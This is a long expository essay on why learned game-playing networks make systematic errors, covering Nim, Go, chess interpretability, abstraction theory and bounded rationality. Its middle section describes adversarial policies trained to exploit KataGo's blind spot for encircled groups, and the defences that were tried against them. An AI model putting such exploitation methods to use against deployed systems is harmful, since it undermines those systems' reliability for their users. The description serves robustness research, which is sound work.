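| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of ones | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Nim-sum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The nim-sum is 1001 in binary, which is 9. A winning move makes it zero, so the player has to flip only the eights and ones digits of one heap. Doing this to the heap of nine reduces it to zero, so the player wins by taking all nine counters. Every other heap would have to grow (the heap of one would become eight), so this is the only winning move.

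Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained an AlphaZero-style program on this game, on a version with a sixth heap of 11, and on one that also has a seventh heap of 13. The three versions have 3,840, 46,080 and 645,120 positions. A table of which positions are won would fit in about 80 kilobytes even for the largest version.

The policy network learned to choose winning moves far more often than a random player with five heaps, but was hardly better than random with seven. The value network's accuracy at telling won positions from lost ones fell from 90 per cent with five heaps to a little over 60 per cent with six and about 50 per cent with seven.

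A program that always answered "won" would match the network's 90 per cent accuracy with five heaps, because only 384 of the 3,840 positions are lost for the player to move. With seven heaps, that program would be right about 94 per cent of the time, and the network did much worse. One possible reason is that the eventual winner and loser take turns in the training games, so wins and losses are about equally common among the training positions. A network that learned nothing from those games would give every position a value near zero.

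Individual positions give clearer evidence. At the start of the five-heap game, the policy network gave the winning move a probability of 97.9 per cent. But when the heap of seven had shrunk to five, leaving 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, it gave 97.4 per cent to taking eight counters from the largest heap, which loses. The only winning move is to take seven from that heap. The search tried that move roughly nine times in about 4.2 million rounds, and only once in the first 65,536. A policy network this confident in a losing move can keep the search away from the winning one for an impractically long time.

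Zhou and Riis call a player a champion if it always gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, and an expert if it plays correctly from every position that can arise. A champion may play incorrectly from positions it avoids. Their five-heap program had learned the right first move but not the rule behind it. With seven heaps, it had learned neither. The nim-sum at the start is 15, and three moves win: taking three from the heap of nine, seven from the heap of eleven or eleven from the heap of thirteen. (Zhou and Riis mistakenly list the first as taking seven.) After 4.2 million rounds, only about 1 per cent of the search's visits had gone to each of the winning moves from the heaps of eleven and thirteen.

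Zhou and Riis attribute these failures to parity, the property of being odd or even. Each digit of the nim-sum is the parity of a column, and changing any single digit in the column reverses it. If one digit is hidden, the rest give no information about the column's parity. In chess, by contrast, a player who sees three-quarters of the board can usually guess fairly well who is ahead. Training improves a network through many small changes, each making its predictions slightly better. But even a rule that uses most of a column predicts parity no better than guessing, so there may be no series of small improvements that leads to the right rule.

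Self-play also produces wrong labels, because early games are nearly random and the player with a winning position often loses. Zhou and Riis had found in earlier work that a modest share of wrong labels left networks guessing the parity of moderately long strings. Without useful estimates, the search doesn't choose better moves than the network, so the cycle of improvement that worked for chess never starts.

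They ran two further experiments with five heaps to test this explanation. In one, they replaced the network with lookup tables and kept the rest of the training the same. The policy table became about twice as accurate as the policy network, but the value table did no better than the value network. In the other, they gave each player separate heaps. The best strategy in this game is to remove one counter at a time, because the first player to run out loses. The network learned this within ten rounds of training. The new game is much easier in every respect, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of parity and is weaker evidence than it seems.

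The program was also small, with a single type of network and at most 100 rounds of search per move in training. Zhou and Riis leave open whether another AlphaZero-style program could master Nim, and they suggest that a network that ignores the order of the heaps might do better. Perfect play in Nim is easy to compute, and programmers have built networks with fixed weights that compute parity perfectly, so a suitable network exists, but training didn't produce it. In chess, networks play most small endings correctly even though nobody has a short rule for perfect play. How well a network learns a game is therefore a poor guide to how hard the game is to compute.

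Similar failures occur in chess, but search usually corrects them. Zhou and Riis gave Leela a chess position that works like a small game of Nim, in which each side wants the other to run out of safe pawn moves. The policy network gave a losing move a probability of 50.4 per cent, and the search corrected this error after examining three positions. In another position, from a game against Stockfish 12, Leela could have forced checkmate in five moves but had not found how after examining more than a million positions. An alpha-beta search would typically find such a checkmate almost instantly, because it doesn't depend on a policy network to suggest the first move.

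### Opponents that look for the mistakes

Even if a program's mistakes are rare, an opponent that has learned where they are can steer every game towards them. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained such an opponent for KataGo. Like AlphaZero, the opponent learned by playing many games, but always against a fixed copy of KataGo. When searching, it queried KataGo's network to predict the replies, but it couldn't read the network's parameters.

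The attack exploits the rule that a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, explains that the attacker first forms a small group and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring, but it remains confident until it is too late and loses all of it.

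This opponent won 97 per cent of its games against KataGo's 2022 network with 4,096 visits per move, far more search than KataGo needs to play at a superhuman level. Wang and colleagues also show a win against a version that used 10 million visits. Yet the opponent loses to amateurs, who can see what it is doing. Amateurs can also beat KataGo by copying the opponent's method, which works against several other strong Go programs too.

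Perfect play works against every opponent, however strange, so a perfect player could not have this weakness. KataGo is at least as far from perfect play as the attacker's results show, and its record against people and other programs doesn't reveal this gap.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developer had already introduced in December 2022, was to start a small share of the training games from positions with rings. The second was to alternate between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training a new attacker, for nine rounds. The third was to train a different kind of network, a vision transformer. KataGo's usual network combines information from neighbouring points, and its developer had suggested that this led it to judge a group's safety by a local method that fails for large rings.

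| Defended program | Attacker's wins | Visits per move by the defender |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo of December 2023, trained on ring positions | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo of May 2024, trained on more of them | 56% | 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds against attackers | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

Each defence worked against the attack it had been trained on. For example, KataGo's developer made the original attack almost useless. But each time, the researchers could train a new attacker that won, usually with another version of the ring. The rings differed in size, shape and contents, but people found them about equally easy to defend against. KataGo had apparently learned about particular rings instead of the danger they had in common.

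The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, an article from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the attacker that beat the December 2023 network in 65 per cent of games won only 27 per cent when KataGo used 65,536 visits. A new attacker trained against the nine-round program won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. The researchers also found a weakness unrelated to rings. KataGo sometimes gave away two stones as if it could capture one in return, although a rule against repeating positions made the recapture illegal. KataGo's network receives information about which moves that rule forbids, so the fault lay in how it had learned to use that information.

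The vision transformer's defeat suggests that the usual type of network isn't the main cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a more likely cause, since a program that plays only copies of itself never faces an opponent that builds rings. They propose training against a much larger variety of attacks or a population of different strategies. In their nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, so more efficient ways of finding attacks would help. They don't rule out a deeper transformer as another solution.

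The newest network they tested dates from May 2024, and evidence since then is mostly anecdotal. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (August 2026), a Chinese news article, reports that Ke Jie, a former world number one who lost to AlphaGo, said people could now beat the best Go programs by playing "stupid", chaotic moves. He claimed this worked even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. That fits what Tseng and colleagues found, but it is only his own account.

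Another result from 2026 seems to have a different explanation. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) describes a match in July in which Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start. Some analysts had thought a person might need six stones. In the deciding game, Shin avoided fights and played for territory, and his estimated chance of winning never fell below 95 per cent. He said afterwards that KataGo doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind. Such risks would be pointless between perfect players, but against someone who makes mistakes, a bad move that sets a trap may be the best chance of winning. The match therefore doesn't show that KataGo misjudged the positions, and Shin doubted that he could win consistently.

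### Looking inside chess networks

These tests show where networks go wrong but not what rules they follow. To find out, researchers have looked for particular kinds of information in the numbers a network computes before it produces its output.

McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. They used linear probes, which are weighted sums of the network's internal numbers, fitted to predict some property of a position, such as the king-safety score from Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation function. The probes could predict many such concepts, although AlphaZero was trained without human games. A probe can show that the information is present, but the network may not use it to choose moves.

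Schut and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero for concepts that people might not already have. They illustrated these concepts with chess positions and had four grandmasters study AlphaZero's moves. The grandmasters then did better on new positions based on the same concepts. This suggests that some of the network's concepts are new to experts and that experts can learn them. With so few players, though, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the concepts and how much from practice. The grandmasters also learned from examples, so the study didn't produce rules that anyone could write down.

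Jenner and colleagues (2024) investigated whether a Leela network looks ahead internally when run without search, using puzzles with one clearly best line of play. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* summarises and builds on their study. In one experiment, Jenner and colleagues ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version with a different answer, for example with a piece removed. They then copied the internal numbers for a single square from the altered run into the original one. If this made the correct move much less likely, the network had been using information at that square.

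The squares that mattered most included the one where the player would move next, after the opponent's reply. Jenner and colleagues also found a connection that carried information from that later square back to the square of the immediate move. Cutting it made the correct move less likely. Probes could often predict the later move. So at least in these puzzles, the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) continued this work on a version of the network with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters, and found more such connections. The evidence comes from short lines of play in positions that the researchers selected because they are hard to solve without looking ahead, so it doesn't show that the network uses the same method in ordinary positions.

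### Right answers that disappear

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* shows that even a working look-ahead mechanism doesn't always determine the move. To see which move the network would choose if it stopped early, the researchers took its internal numbers after each of its 15 layers and fed them through the part that normally produces the final move probabilities. The network's chess rating rose from 609 after the first layer to 1117 after the twelfth, then to 2268 at the end.

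In some puzzles, the network ranked the right move first at a middle layer but not in its final output. The researchers collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles. Nearly half ended in checkmate, and in about half of those the checkmate was two moves away. The solution usually began with a check or a capture, and 87.3 per cent of the solutions involved a sacrifice. In 68.3 per cent of the puzzles, the network chose a quiet move instead.

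The look-ahead mechanism seemed to be working on the forgotten puzzles. The researchers repeated the earlier experiments on them and got similar results, though the effects were somewhat smaller. A probe could predict the player's next move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for puzzles that the network solved. In 97 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the network's value output also rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move it chose.

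The researchers think a learned preference for safe play overrides the solution. Using Stockfish 8's formulas again, they found that the last layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. They then adjusted the network's internal numbers near the end to reduce the weight it gave to the opponent's threats, and the adjusted network solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles.

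This shows that the preference affects the answers, but the adjustment did more than recover lost solutions. With it, the network solved 92.4 per cent of a general set of puzzles, up from 88.6 per cent, including about a third of those that no layer had solved before. It also failed 129 puzzles that it had previously got right. Aggressive moves work well in puzzles, so a network that takes more risks will do better on them whether or not it had already found the solution. The same change might make it weaker in ordinary games, as extra training on puzzles did for another Leela network.

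The override most likely happens because these positions never came up in training, and the network applied a preference that works well in typical games to positions where it fails. The training goal doesn't explain it, because the network would have learned to play the solution if the positions had come up. Leela's policy output learns to imitate a search, and when the researchers ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, the correct move got 93.1 per cent of the visits on average. The full program can still recover by searching, but it needs more search than it would if it used the move probabilities from the second-to-last layer.

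The researchers don't know how the network's parameters produce this preference. They located much of the override in the final layer, but "safety" is their own description, based on formulas that people wrote for another program. The network may be responding to something that only resembles safety. The researchers found forgotten puzzles in several Leela networks but tested the cause in only one.

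Researchers also cannot yet use these methods to list the positions that a network will evaluate incorrectly. Wang and colleagues discovered KataGo's blind spot by training an opponent to beat it. Several years later, nobody has stated the rule that KataGo's network uses to evaluate whether a group of stones is safe.

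## Simplified descriptions and what happens to the rules

People can lose an exact rule by simplifying a problem, even when they fully understand the simplified version. An abstraction is a simplified description that treats many states as one. "White is a rook ahead", for example, covers an enormous number of chess positions. The rules determine what can follow from each position, but they may not determine what follows when all we know is that White is a rook ahead.

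For example, suppose a number between 0 and 7 increases by 3 at each step, wrapping round at 8, so 6 is followed by 1. Starting from 0, it takes all eight values before returning to 0.

| Number | 0 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even | even | odd | even | odd | even | odd | even | odd |
| Low (0–3) or high (4–7) | low | low | high | low | high | high | low | high |

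If we record only whether the number is odd or even, the law is still exact, because the label flips at every step. Recording only whether the number is low or high loses that exactness. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 are followed by high numbers, but 0 is followed by 3, which is low, so low is followed by high three times in four. Nothing in the system is random, and the fraction appears because the label "low" doesn't distinguish 0 from the other three numbers.

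Earlier labels now help predict the next one, whereas earlier numbers added nothing once the current number was known. After two lows in a row, the number must be 3, so the next label is always high. After a high and then a low, the next label is high only two times in three. The last four labels are always enough to identify the number, and so to predict every later label exactly. But storing four labels takes four bits, while storing the number takes only three.

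### The condition for an exact law

Let *f*(*x*) be the state that follows *x*, and let φ(*x*) be its label. The labels follow an exact law if any two states with the same label lead to states with the same label:

if φ(*x*) = φ(*y*), then φ(*f*(*x*)) = φ(*f*(*y*)).

Odd and even numbers meet this condition. The low numbers 0 and 1 violate it, because 0 leads to a low number and 1 to a high one.

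For systems whose rules involve chance, the mathematicians John Kemeny and Laurie Snell gave a similar condition in 1960, called lumpability. For any two labels A and B, every state labelled A must have the same total probability of moving to a state labelled B. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the number increases by 2 or by 3. The odd-or-even label then flips with a probability of one half, whatever the number is, and knowing earlier labels doesn't improve the prediction. This law is statistical but complete, unlike the three-in-four law for low numbers, which leaves out information that would improve the forecast.

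In a game, the players' choices matter as well. The corresponding condition is called bisimulation. Two states count as equivalent only if they agree on everything that affects the result, such as whether the game is over, and if every move from one has a counterpart from the other that leads to an equivalent state. Mirror-image positions in a chess ending without castling are equivalent in this sense, which is why tablebases can store one of them. (The op1 tables are exact for a different reason, since they leave out whole positions instead of details.)

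A standard procedure finds the simplest exact description that includes a given label. It starts with one group of states for each label, splits any group whose members lead to different groups, and repeats until nothing changes. With low and high as the starting labels, the first round separates 0 from 1, 2 and 3, and 4 from 5, 6 and 7. The second separates 1 from 2 and 3, and 5 from 6 and 7. The third puts every number in its own group. The simplest exact description that includes "low or high" is therefore the number itself.

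Robert Paige and Robert Tarjan published a fast version of this procedure in 1987. Its running time grows only slightly faster than the number of transitions between states. It is still far too slow for many systems with short descriptions, because a system of 64 on-off switches has 2<sup>64</sup>, or about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup>, states.

Even checking a single proposed abstraction can be hard. Suppose a machine has *n* switches and a lamp. The switches never change, and at each step the lamp comes on if their settings satisfy every condition in a 3-SAT problem and goes off if they don't. Suppose also that having all the switches off fails the conditions. If no other setting satisfies them, someone who records only the lamp has an exact law, "the lamp is off after every step". If some setting does, the lamp's next state depends on the switches, which that person doesn't record, so the lamp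 alone follows no exact law. A method that always quickly determines whether the lamp follows an exact law would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

A harder task is to recover laws from coarse observations without knowing the underlying rules. Michael (2007), in *On the Learnability of Causal Domains*, considered a learner that sees a situation before and after a change but none of the steps in between. For example, it might see someone press a button and a light come on, but not the current flowing or the wire heating up. The learner has to judge whether the second situation follows from the first. Michael showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient learner can be sure of doing even slightly better than guessing in general. This holds even if the hidden laws are quite simple and the learner can choose experiments, and it holds for any kind of model the learner might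 build. A chess program has a much easier task because it knows the effect of every move.

### A rook ahead

Material is a convenient abstraction in chess, but it doesn't determine the result. Suppose White has a king on h1 and a rook on d4, and Black has only a king, on e5. If it is Black's turn, the king captures the rook and the game is drawn. With the rook on d1 instead, the material is the same, but White can force checkmate.

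This ending has few enough positions that the exceptions can be counted. A well-known table by Michael Bain and Arthur van Hoff covers 28,056 positions with Black to move, counting mirror images once, and 2,796 of them are draws. The side with the rook therefore wins in about 90 per cent of these positions.

In real games, these positions don't occur equally often. Competent players rarely leave a rook where the enemy king can take it, so the share of wins in their games should be higher. In the number example, the cycle visits each number equally often, which fixes the fraction at three in four, but the rules of chess don't determine how often players reach each position. The claim "a rook ahead usually wins" therefore needs evidence from games, and the percentage may change with the players.

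For someone who knows only the material count, the game's history also helps predict the result, although a complete description of the position would make it irrelevant. A strong player who has just sacrificed a rook probably has an attack in return, so the side that is ahead should win less often than if its opponent had lost the rook by an oversight.

Adding details to the description, such as whose turn it is and whether any piece is under attack, leaves fewer exceptions. A description with only three labels (won, drawn and lost) gives the result exactly, but assigning those labels means computing the minimax value, which is the original problem. A useful abstraction has to be easy to compute as well as informative.

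### Dropping part of a puzzle

For some puzzles, a simplified description gives a guaranteed bound on the answer. One example is the pattern database, which Joseph Culberson and Jonathan Schaeffer introduced in the 1990s for the Fifteen Puzzle, the 4 × 4 version of the Eight Puzzle. Richard Korf used pattern databases in 1997 to find shortest solutions to Rubik's Cube.

A Rubik's Cube has about 4.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> positions, too many to store in a table. If a program ignores everything except the eight corner pieces, only 88,179,840 arrangements remain. The program works backwards from the solved corners and stores the fewest turns needed to solve each arrangement. Any sequence that solves the whole cube also solves the corners, so the stored number is never higher than the number of turns the whole cube needs.

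Suppose a program is looking for a solution of at most 15 turns. It has already made 7, and the table shows that the corners need at least 9 more. The total would be at least 16, so the program can abandon this line without missing a solution. The estimates in most chess programs give no such guarantee.

The corners of a Rubik's Cube follow exact rules, since each turn moves them in the same way wherever the other pieces are. The number of moves needed to solve the corners is still only a lower bound on the number needed to solve the whole cube, because the corners can be in place while the other pieces are scrambled. Bisimulation rules this out by requiring equivalent states to be either all solved or all unsolved.

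Combining several patterns can give a stronger bound. Korf and Ariel Felner divided the tiles of the Fifteen Puzzle into a group of seven and a group of eight. For each group, they stored the smallest number of moves that its own tiles must make. Every move slides only one tile, so the two numbers can be added without counting any move twice. The tables have about 577 million entries, compared with about 10<sup>13</sup> solvable positions of the full puzzle. In tests Korf and Felner published in 2002, the average search for a shortest solution fell from about 400 million positions with a simpler bound to about 37,000 with this one.

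This method doesn't transfer easily to chess. Ignoring part of a one-player puzzle can only make it easier, so the error is always in the same direction. In chess, ignoring a black bishop may help White by removing a defender, or help Black by removing an obstacle in front of a rook. The simplified game could therefore be better or worse for White than the real one.

### False assumptions for hearts

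A simplified description can lead to good decisions even when its rules and its answers are both inexact. In *Mechanical Generation of Heuristics for Intractable Theories*, Ellman (1988) described POLLYANNA, a program that simplified theories by adding assumptions that are usually false. Ellman tested it mainly on the card game hearts.

Hearts has four players with thirteen cards each. In each of thirteen rounds, called tricks, everyone plays one card, following the suit of the first card if they can. Whoever plays the highest card of that suit takes the trick and any points in it. Each heart is worth one point and the queen of spades is worth thirteen. Players try to score as few points as possible.

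The exact theory evaluates a card by working out how all four players would continue, then averaging the player's final score over every possible deal of the hidden cards. At the start, the 39 hidden cards can be distributed among the opponents in about 8.4 × 10<sup>16</sup> ways. POLLYANNA used three general assumptions to replace parts of this calculation.

| Assumption | In symbols | Example in hearts |
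|---|---|---|
| A quantity is constant | *F*(*x*) = *C* | Later tricks add the same amount to the score, whatever card the player chooses now |
| All values are equally likely | P(*f* = *v*) = 1/(number of values of *f*) | A player is as likely to take a trick as not |
| Two quantities are independent | P(*p* and *q*) = P(*p*) × P(*q*) | The points in a trick don't depend on who takes it |

The third assumption lets the program estimate the expected points from playing a card as the probability of taking the trick times the average number of points in it. This is false in general. For example, a player with no card of the suit led can't take the trick, but may discard the queen of spades on it.

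The program can then simplify either factor. If it ignores differences in the points, only the probability of taking the trick matters, so the rule is to play the lowest card. If it assumes that every card has an even chance of taking the trick, only the points matter, so the rule is to play the card with the fewest points. A player choosing whether to lead the two of hearts or the king of clubs would play the two under the first rule and the king under the second.

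Further versions also account for later tricks, by assuming that opponents are equally likely to play any card in the deck. A player who follows them gets rid of high cards, or cards with many points, whenever this is safe. In all, Ellman described six such theories. Their probabilities can be badly wrong, and some don't add up to one. But a player only needs to know which card is best, so a wrong estimate does no harm if it leaves the order of the cards unchanged.

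The assumptions alone don't show which theories are good, so POLLYANNA tested the theories on examples. Another program supplied these, using an experienced student's strategy and recording all 52 decisions in each simulated game. A theory's accuracy was the chance that a card picked at random from those it rated best was also among the other program's best cards. POLLYANNA measured how much computation each theory needed by counting basic operations. It started with the theory that needed the fewest operations and tried those needing more only when the earlier ones failed.

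In the later dissertation, Ellman reported that the theories ranged gradually from fast but often wrong to slower but more accurate. Which one to use depends on the situation, since even a very crude theory is useful to a player about to run out of time. Some theories did worse than random play. One of these always played the highest card, which reduces the risk of taking the next trick but tends to win the current one.

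The best efficient theories reached the level of a human novice. Better ones ran into what Ellman called efficiency cliffs, where the next improvement required adding up the probabilities of every hand an opponent might hold. A player who has just seen their own cards faces about 8.1 billion such hands. People reduce these to at most 560 cases by considering only how many cards an opponent has in each suit. Ellman suggested giving POLLYANNA this abstraction, but it would work only if a person first described the hands in a way that separated the number of cards in a suit from the cards themselves.

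POLLYANNA's success in finding sensible rules for hearts is not very surprising, because Ellman had developed its assumptions by trying to derive rules that players already used. A second test is stronger evidence, because the same assumptions, unchanged, produced a plausible rule for scheduling jobs on one machine: start with the job whose latest possible starting time comes first. A three-hour job due at five o'clock must start by two, so it goes ahead of a one-hour job due at four. In both tests, though, a person decided where to apply each assumption. Ellman calculated that one way of automating these decisions would have produced over 52 million candidate theories for hearts, compared with 72 under human guidance.

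POLLYANNA had to give an answer in every situation. *Applying Abstraction and Simplification to Learn in Intractable Domains* describes a method that instead learns rules that cover only some situations but are correct as long as its simplifying assumptions hold. The method starts with small problems and uses the results to simplify larger ones. It suits someone who can fall back on a slower method when no rule applies, but not a hearts player, who always has to play a card.

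### A model that only has to get the values right

MuZero, which Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2019, learns its own simplified description of a game. AlphaZero uses the rules to work out the position after each move in its search. MuZero uses three learned functions instead:

1. The first converts the current position into a list of numbers, the internal state.
2. The second takes an internal state and a possible move, and produces the next internal state.
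3. The third takes an internal state and produces move probabilities and an expected result, like AlphaZero's policy and value outputs.

During training, the program takes a position from one of its own games and runs the second function through the next five moves. It then adjusts all three functions towards the search's choices and the game's result, the same two targets AlphaZero uses. The training doesn't require the internal state to show where the pieces are. After the first move, the search may consider illegal moves or continue past the end of the game.

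MuZero matched AlphaZero's strength in chess and shogi, and slightly exceeded it in Go with less computation per position. So a search doesn't need exact rules to choose superhuman moves. But the rules still determined which moves MuZero could play in the games it learned from, and who won them.

In the counter game, where players take one or two counters at a time, a model can misdescribe the game and still give the right result. Suppose a player remembers only the remainder when the number of counters is divided by three. This is not a bisimulation, because piles of zero and three have the same remainder but the game is over only at zero. In a model based on remainders, play would never end. The model still gives the right value for every pile, as long as the player knows that a remainder of zero is lost. The player has to get that fact from the real game, because the endless version is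 equally consistent with a remainder of one or two being the lost one.

In 2020 Christopher Grimm and colleagues gave a general definition of this property, value equivalence. Take a policy, meaning a way of choosing moves, and a function *v* that assigns a value to every state. From a state *s*, a model predicts an immediate reward *r* and a next state *s*′, which gives an expected value of

E[*r* + *v*(*s*′)].

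Given a set of policies and a set of functions, a model is value equivalent to the real game if it gives the same expected value as the game from every state, for every policy and function in the sets. It may get everything else wrong. The more policies and functions the sets include, the fewer models qualify. If the sets include every possible policy and function, a model must have exactly the right probabilities and expected rewards.

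A model that is good enough for one way of playing may therefore fail for another. Jinke He and colleagues tested this on tasks much simpler than chess and found that MuZero's learned models were unreliable for judging policies unlike those that had produced the training data. The policy network partly made up for this by steering the search towards moves for which the model was more accurate. MuZero's results show that its model works well with its own policy, but they don't establish that the model has captured the rules.

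### Simple laws for complicated automata

The physicist and programmer Stephen Wolfram has argued since the 1980s that many systems with simple rules are computationally irreducible, meaning that no method can predict what they will do substantially faster than carrying out every step. His standard examples are elementary cellular automata, the rows of cells that Finzi and colleagues used in their experiments. Wolfram sorted the automata's behaviour into four classes, including one that looks random and another that produces complicated interacting patterns.

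Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld (2004) asked whether such systems might still have exact laws for a simplified description. They grouped the cells into blocks of *N* and gave each block a single label, P. They then looked for a simpler automaton *g* whose single step matches *N* steps of the original, *f*:

P(*f*<sup>*N*</sup>(*x*)) = *g*(P(*x*)).

This is the condition for an exact abstraction, applied to *N* steps at a time. Researchers found such laws for 240 of the 256 elementary automata, using blocks of two to four cells.

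Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. A cell becomes black if it and both its neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. Otherwise it becomes white. We can group the cells into blocks of three and label a block 1 if all three cells are black and 0 otherwise.

Single black neighbours can produce two black cells side by side, but never three. Three black cells in a row must therefore come from five in a row one step earlier, seven two steps earlier and nine three steps earlier. So a block is labelled 1 after three steps only if it and the blocks on both sides were labelled 1 before. The converse also holds, because nine black cells produce seven, then five, then three. The labels therefore follow rule 128 exactly, in which a cell stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black.

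This law is exact, but it gives little information. In a random starting row, one block in eight is entirely black. The share falls to 1 in 512 after three steps and 1 in 32,768 after six. Almost every block is then labeled 0, and the law doesn't describe the complicated patterns inside those blocks.

Israeli and Goldenfeld also found a simplified law for rule 110, which Matthew Cook had proved can carry out any computation. No simplified law can answer every question about such a system, because those questions include whether an arbitrary program ever stops. Their results are compatible with Wolfram's claim if it is about predicting every cell, but they refute the idea that an irreducible system can have no simple, exact laws. Finzi and colleagues similarly argue that an observer who can't simulate every cell of Conway's Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton, can still learn what kinds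 of moving object appear and how they behave.

The 16 automata for which no simplification was found include rule 30, on which Finzi and colleagues' networks had made no progress. This doesn't prove that rule 30 has no simplified law, because larger blocks might work. But searching larger blocks soon becomes impractical. There are 2<sup>16</sup> = 65,536 ways to assign two labels to the patterns of a four-cell block, about 4.3 billion for five cells, and about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> for six.

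### An exact law that is too hard to compute

In chemistry, researchers know that an exact simplified law exists but cannot compute it efficiently in general. The Schrödinger equation describes how electrons behave in a molecule, apart from small corrections that matter mainly for heavy atoms. Its solution, the wave function, depends on the positions of all the electrons at once. A water molecule has ten electrons, each with three coordinates, so storing the wave function at only ten points along each coordinate would take 10<sup>30</sup> numbers.

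The electron density, which shows how much of the electron cloud is at each point in space, would take only 1,000 numbers on the same grid. In 1964 Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that the density is enough to determine a molecule's lowest possible energy. There is a functional *F*, a rule that assigns a number to each density, such that the lowest energy is

*E* = min<sub>*n*</sub> { *F*[*n*] + ∫ *v*(**r**) *n*(**r**) d**r** }.

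Here *n* is the density, and the integral is the energy of the electrons' attraction to the nuclei. *F* covers the electrons' motion and mutual repulsion, and it is the same for every molecule.

The proof doesn't supply a practical formula for *F*. Mel Levy showed in 1979 that *F* can be defined as the lowest combined energy of motion and repulsion among all wave functions with the density *n*. This definition is exact, but it requires searching through the enormous wave functions that the density was meant to replace.

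Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete showed in 2009 that the difficulty is probably unavoidable. They proved that an efficient way to compute the functional would solve every problem in QMA, the counterpart of NP for quantum computers. Most theorists believe that even quantum computers can't solve all these problems efficiently. QMA includes all of NP, so an efficient method on an ordinary computer would also imply P = NP. The result concerns the worst case, and the proof uses electrons in specially designed magnetic fields, so the molecules that chemists study may be easier.

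Chemists use approximate functionals. In 1965 Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham found a way to compute most of the energy directly, which leaves a smaller part, the exchange-correlation energy, to approximate. Researchers have since proposed hundreds of formulas for it, using known properties of the exact functional, measurements, and calculations that take more computing time.

Some researchers now train neural networks for this purpose. In June 2025 Giulia Luise and colleagues at Microsoft Research introduced Skala, a functional that they trained mainly on the energies needed to separate molecules into atoms. On W4-17, a standard test set of such energies for small molecules, its average error was 1.06 kilocalories per mole. Chemists usually aim for an error of about 1, because at room temperature an error that large in a reaction's energy barrier changes the reaction's predicted speed about fivefold.

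Skala's errors were larger, with a weighted average of 3.89 kilocalories per mole, on a broader collection of 55 test sets that includes reaction energies, energy barriers and the forces between molecules. On W4-17, the error fell to 0.85 when the researchers left out molecules in which several arrangements of the electrons are important at once, a situation that approximate functionals have long handled badly. The training energies came from slower methods that are also approximate, because exact solutions are available only for the smallest molecules.

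## Deciding how much to compute and what to leave out

A chemist who uses an approximate functional gives up some accuracy to get an answer in reasonable time, and a chess player makes a similar choice on every move. Because the exact answer is impractical to compute, we need another standard for judging these choices.

Simon (1976), in *From substantive to procedural rationality*, distinguished two standards of rationality. Behaviour is substantively rational if it is the best way to achieve given goals in given conditions. If someone wants the cheapest diet that contains enough of every nutrient, the prices and nutrient contents of the foods determine the answer, however the person arrives at it. Behaviour is procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation, meaning that the person used a good method given how much they could compute.

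Chess was one of Simon's examples. Neither people nor computers had achieved substantive rationality in it, and apart from lists of openings, chess books consist mostly of procedural advice about which features of a position to notice and which moves to examine. Studies had found that expert players seldom consider as many as 100 branches before moving. They recognise common patterns from memory. They also stop searching when they find a move that is good enough for what they hope to get from the position, which Simon called satisficing. A player who needs only a draw, for example, can stop at the first safe line instead of looking for a win.

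Satisficing provides no way to decide how high to set the target, or to tell whether a different way of searching would have found a better move in the same time.

### The best program for a given machine

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) gives exact definitions that answer both questions in principle. Let *f* be a complete specification of what an agent does at each moment, given everything it has observed so far. Let V(*f*, **E**) be its expected score in a set of environments **E**, weighted by how likely each environment is. A perfectly rational agent follows

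*f*<sub>opt</sub> = argmax<sub>*f*</sub> V(*f*, **E**),

where "argmax" means the *f* with the highest score. This definition allows every possible *f*, including those that no computer could carry out in time. Now let *M* be a particular machine and L<sub>*M*</sub> the set of programs it can run. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program

*l*<sub>opt</sub> = argmax<sub>*l* ∈ L<sub>*M*</sub></sub> V(*l*, *M*, **E**).

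Suppose the environments are tournament games against human grandmasters, and the machine is an ordinary personal computer. A perfectly rational agent would always instantly choose the move with the highest expected score. A program that searched every line to the end of the game would eventually find a minimax move, but it would lose on time first. Under bounded optimality, that program's score is the one it would get in actual play, which is zero.

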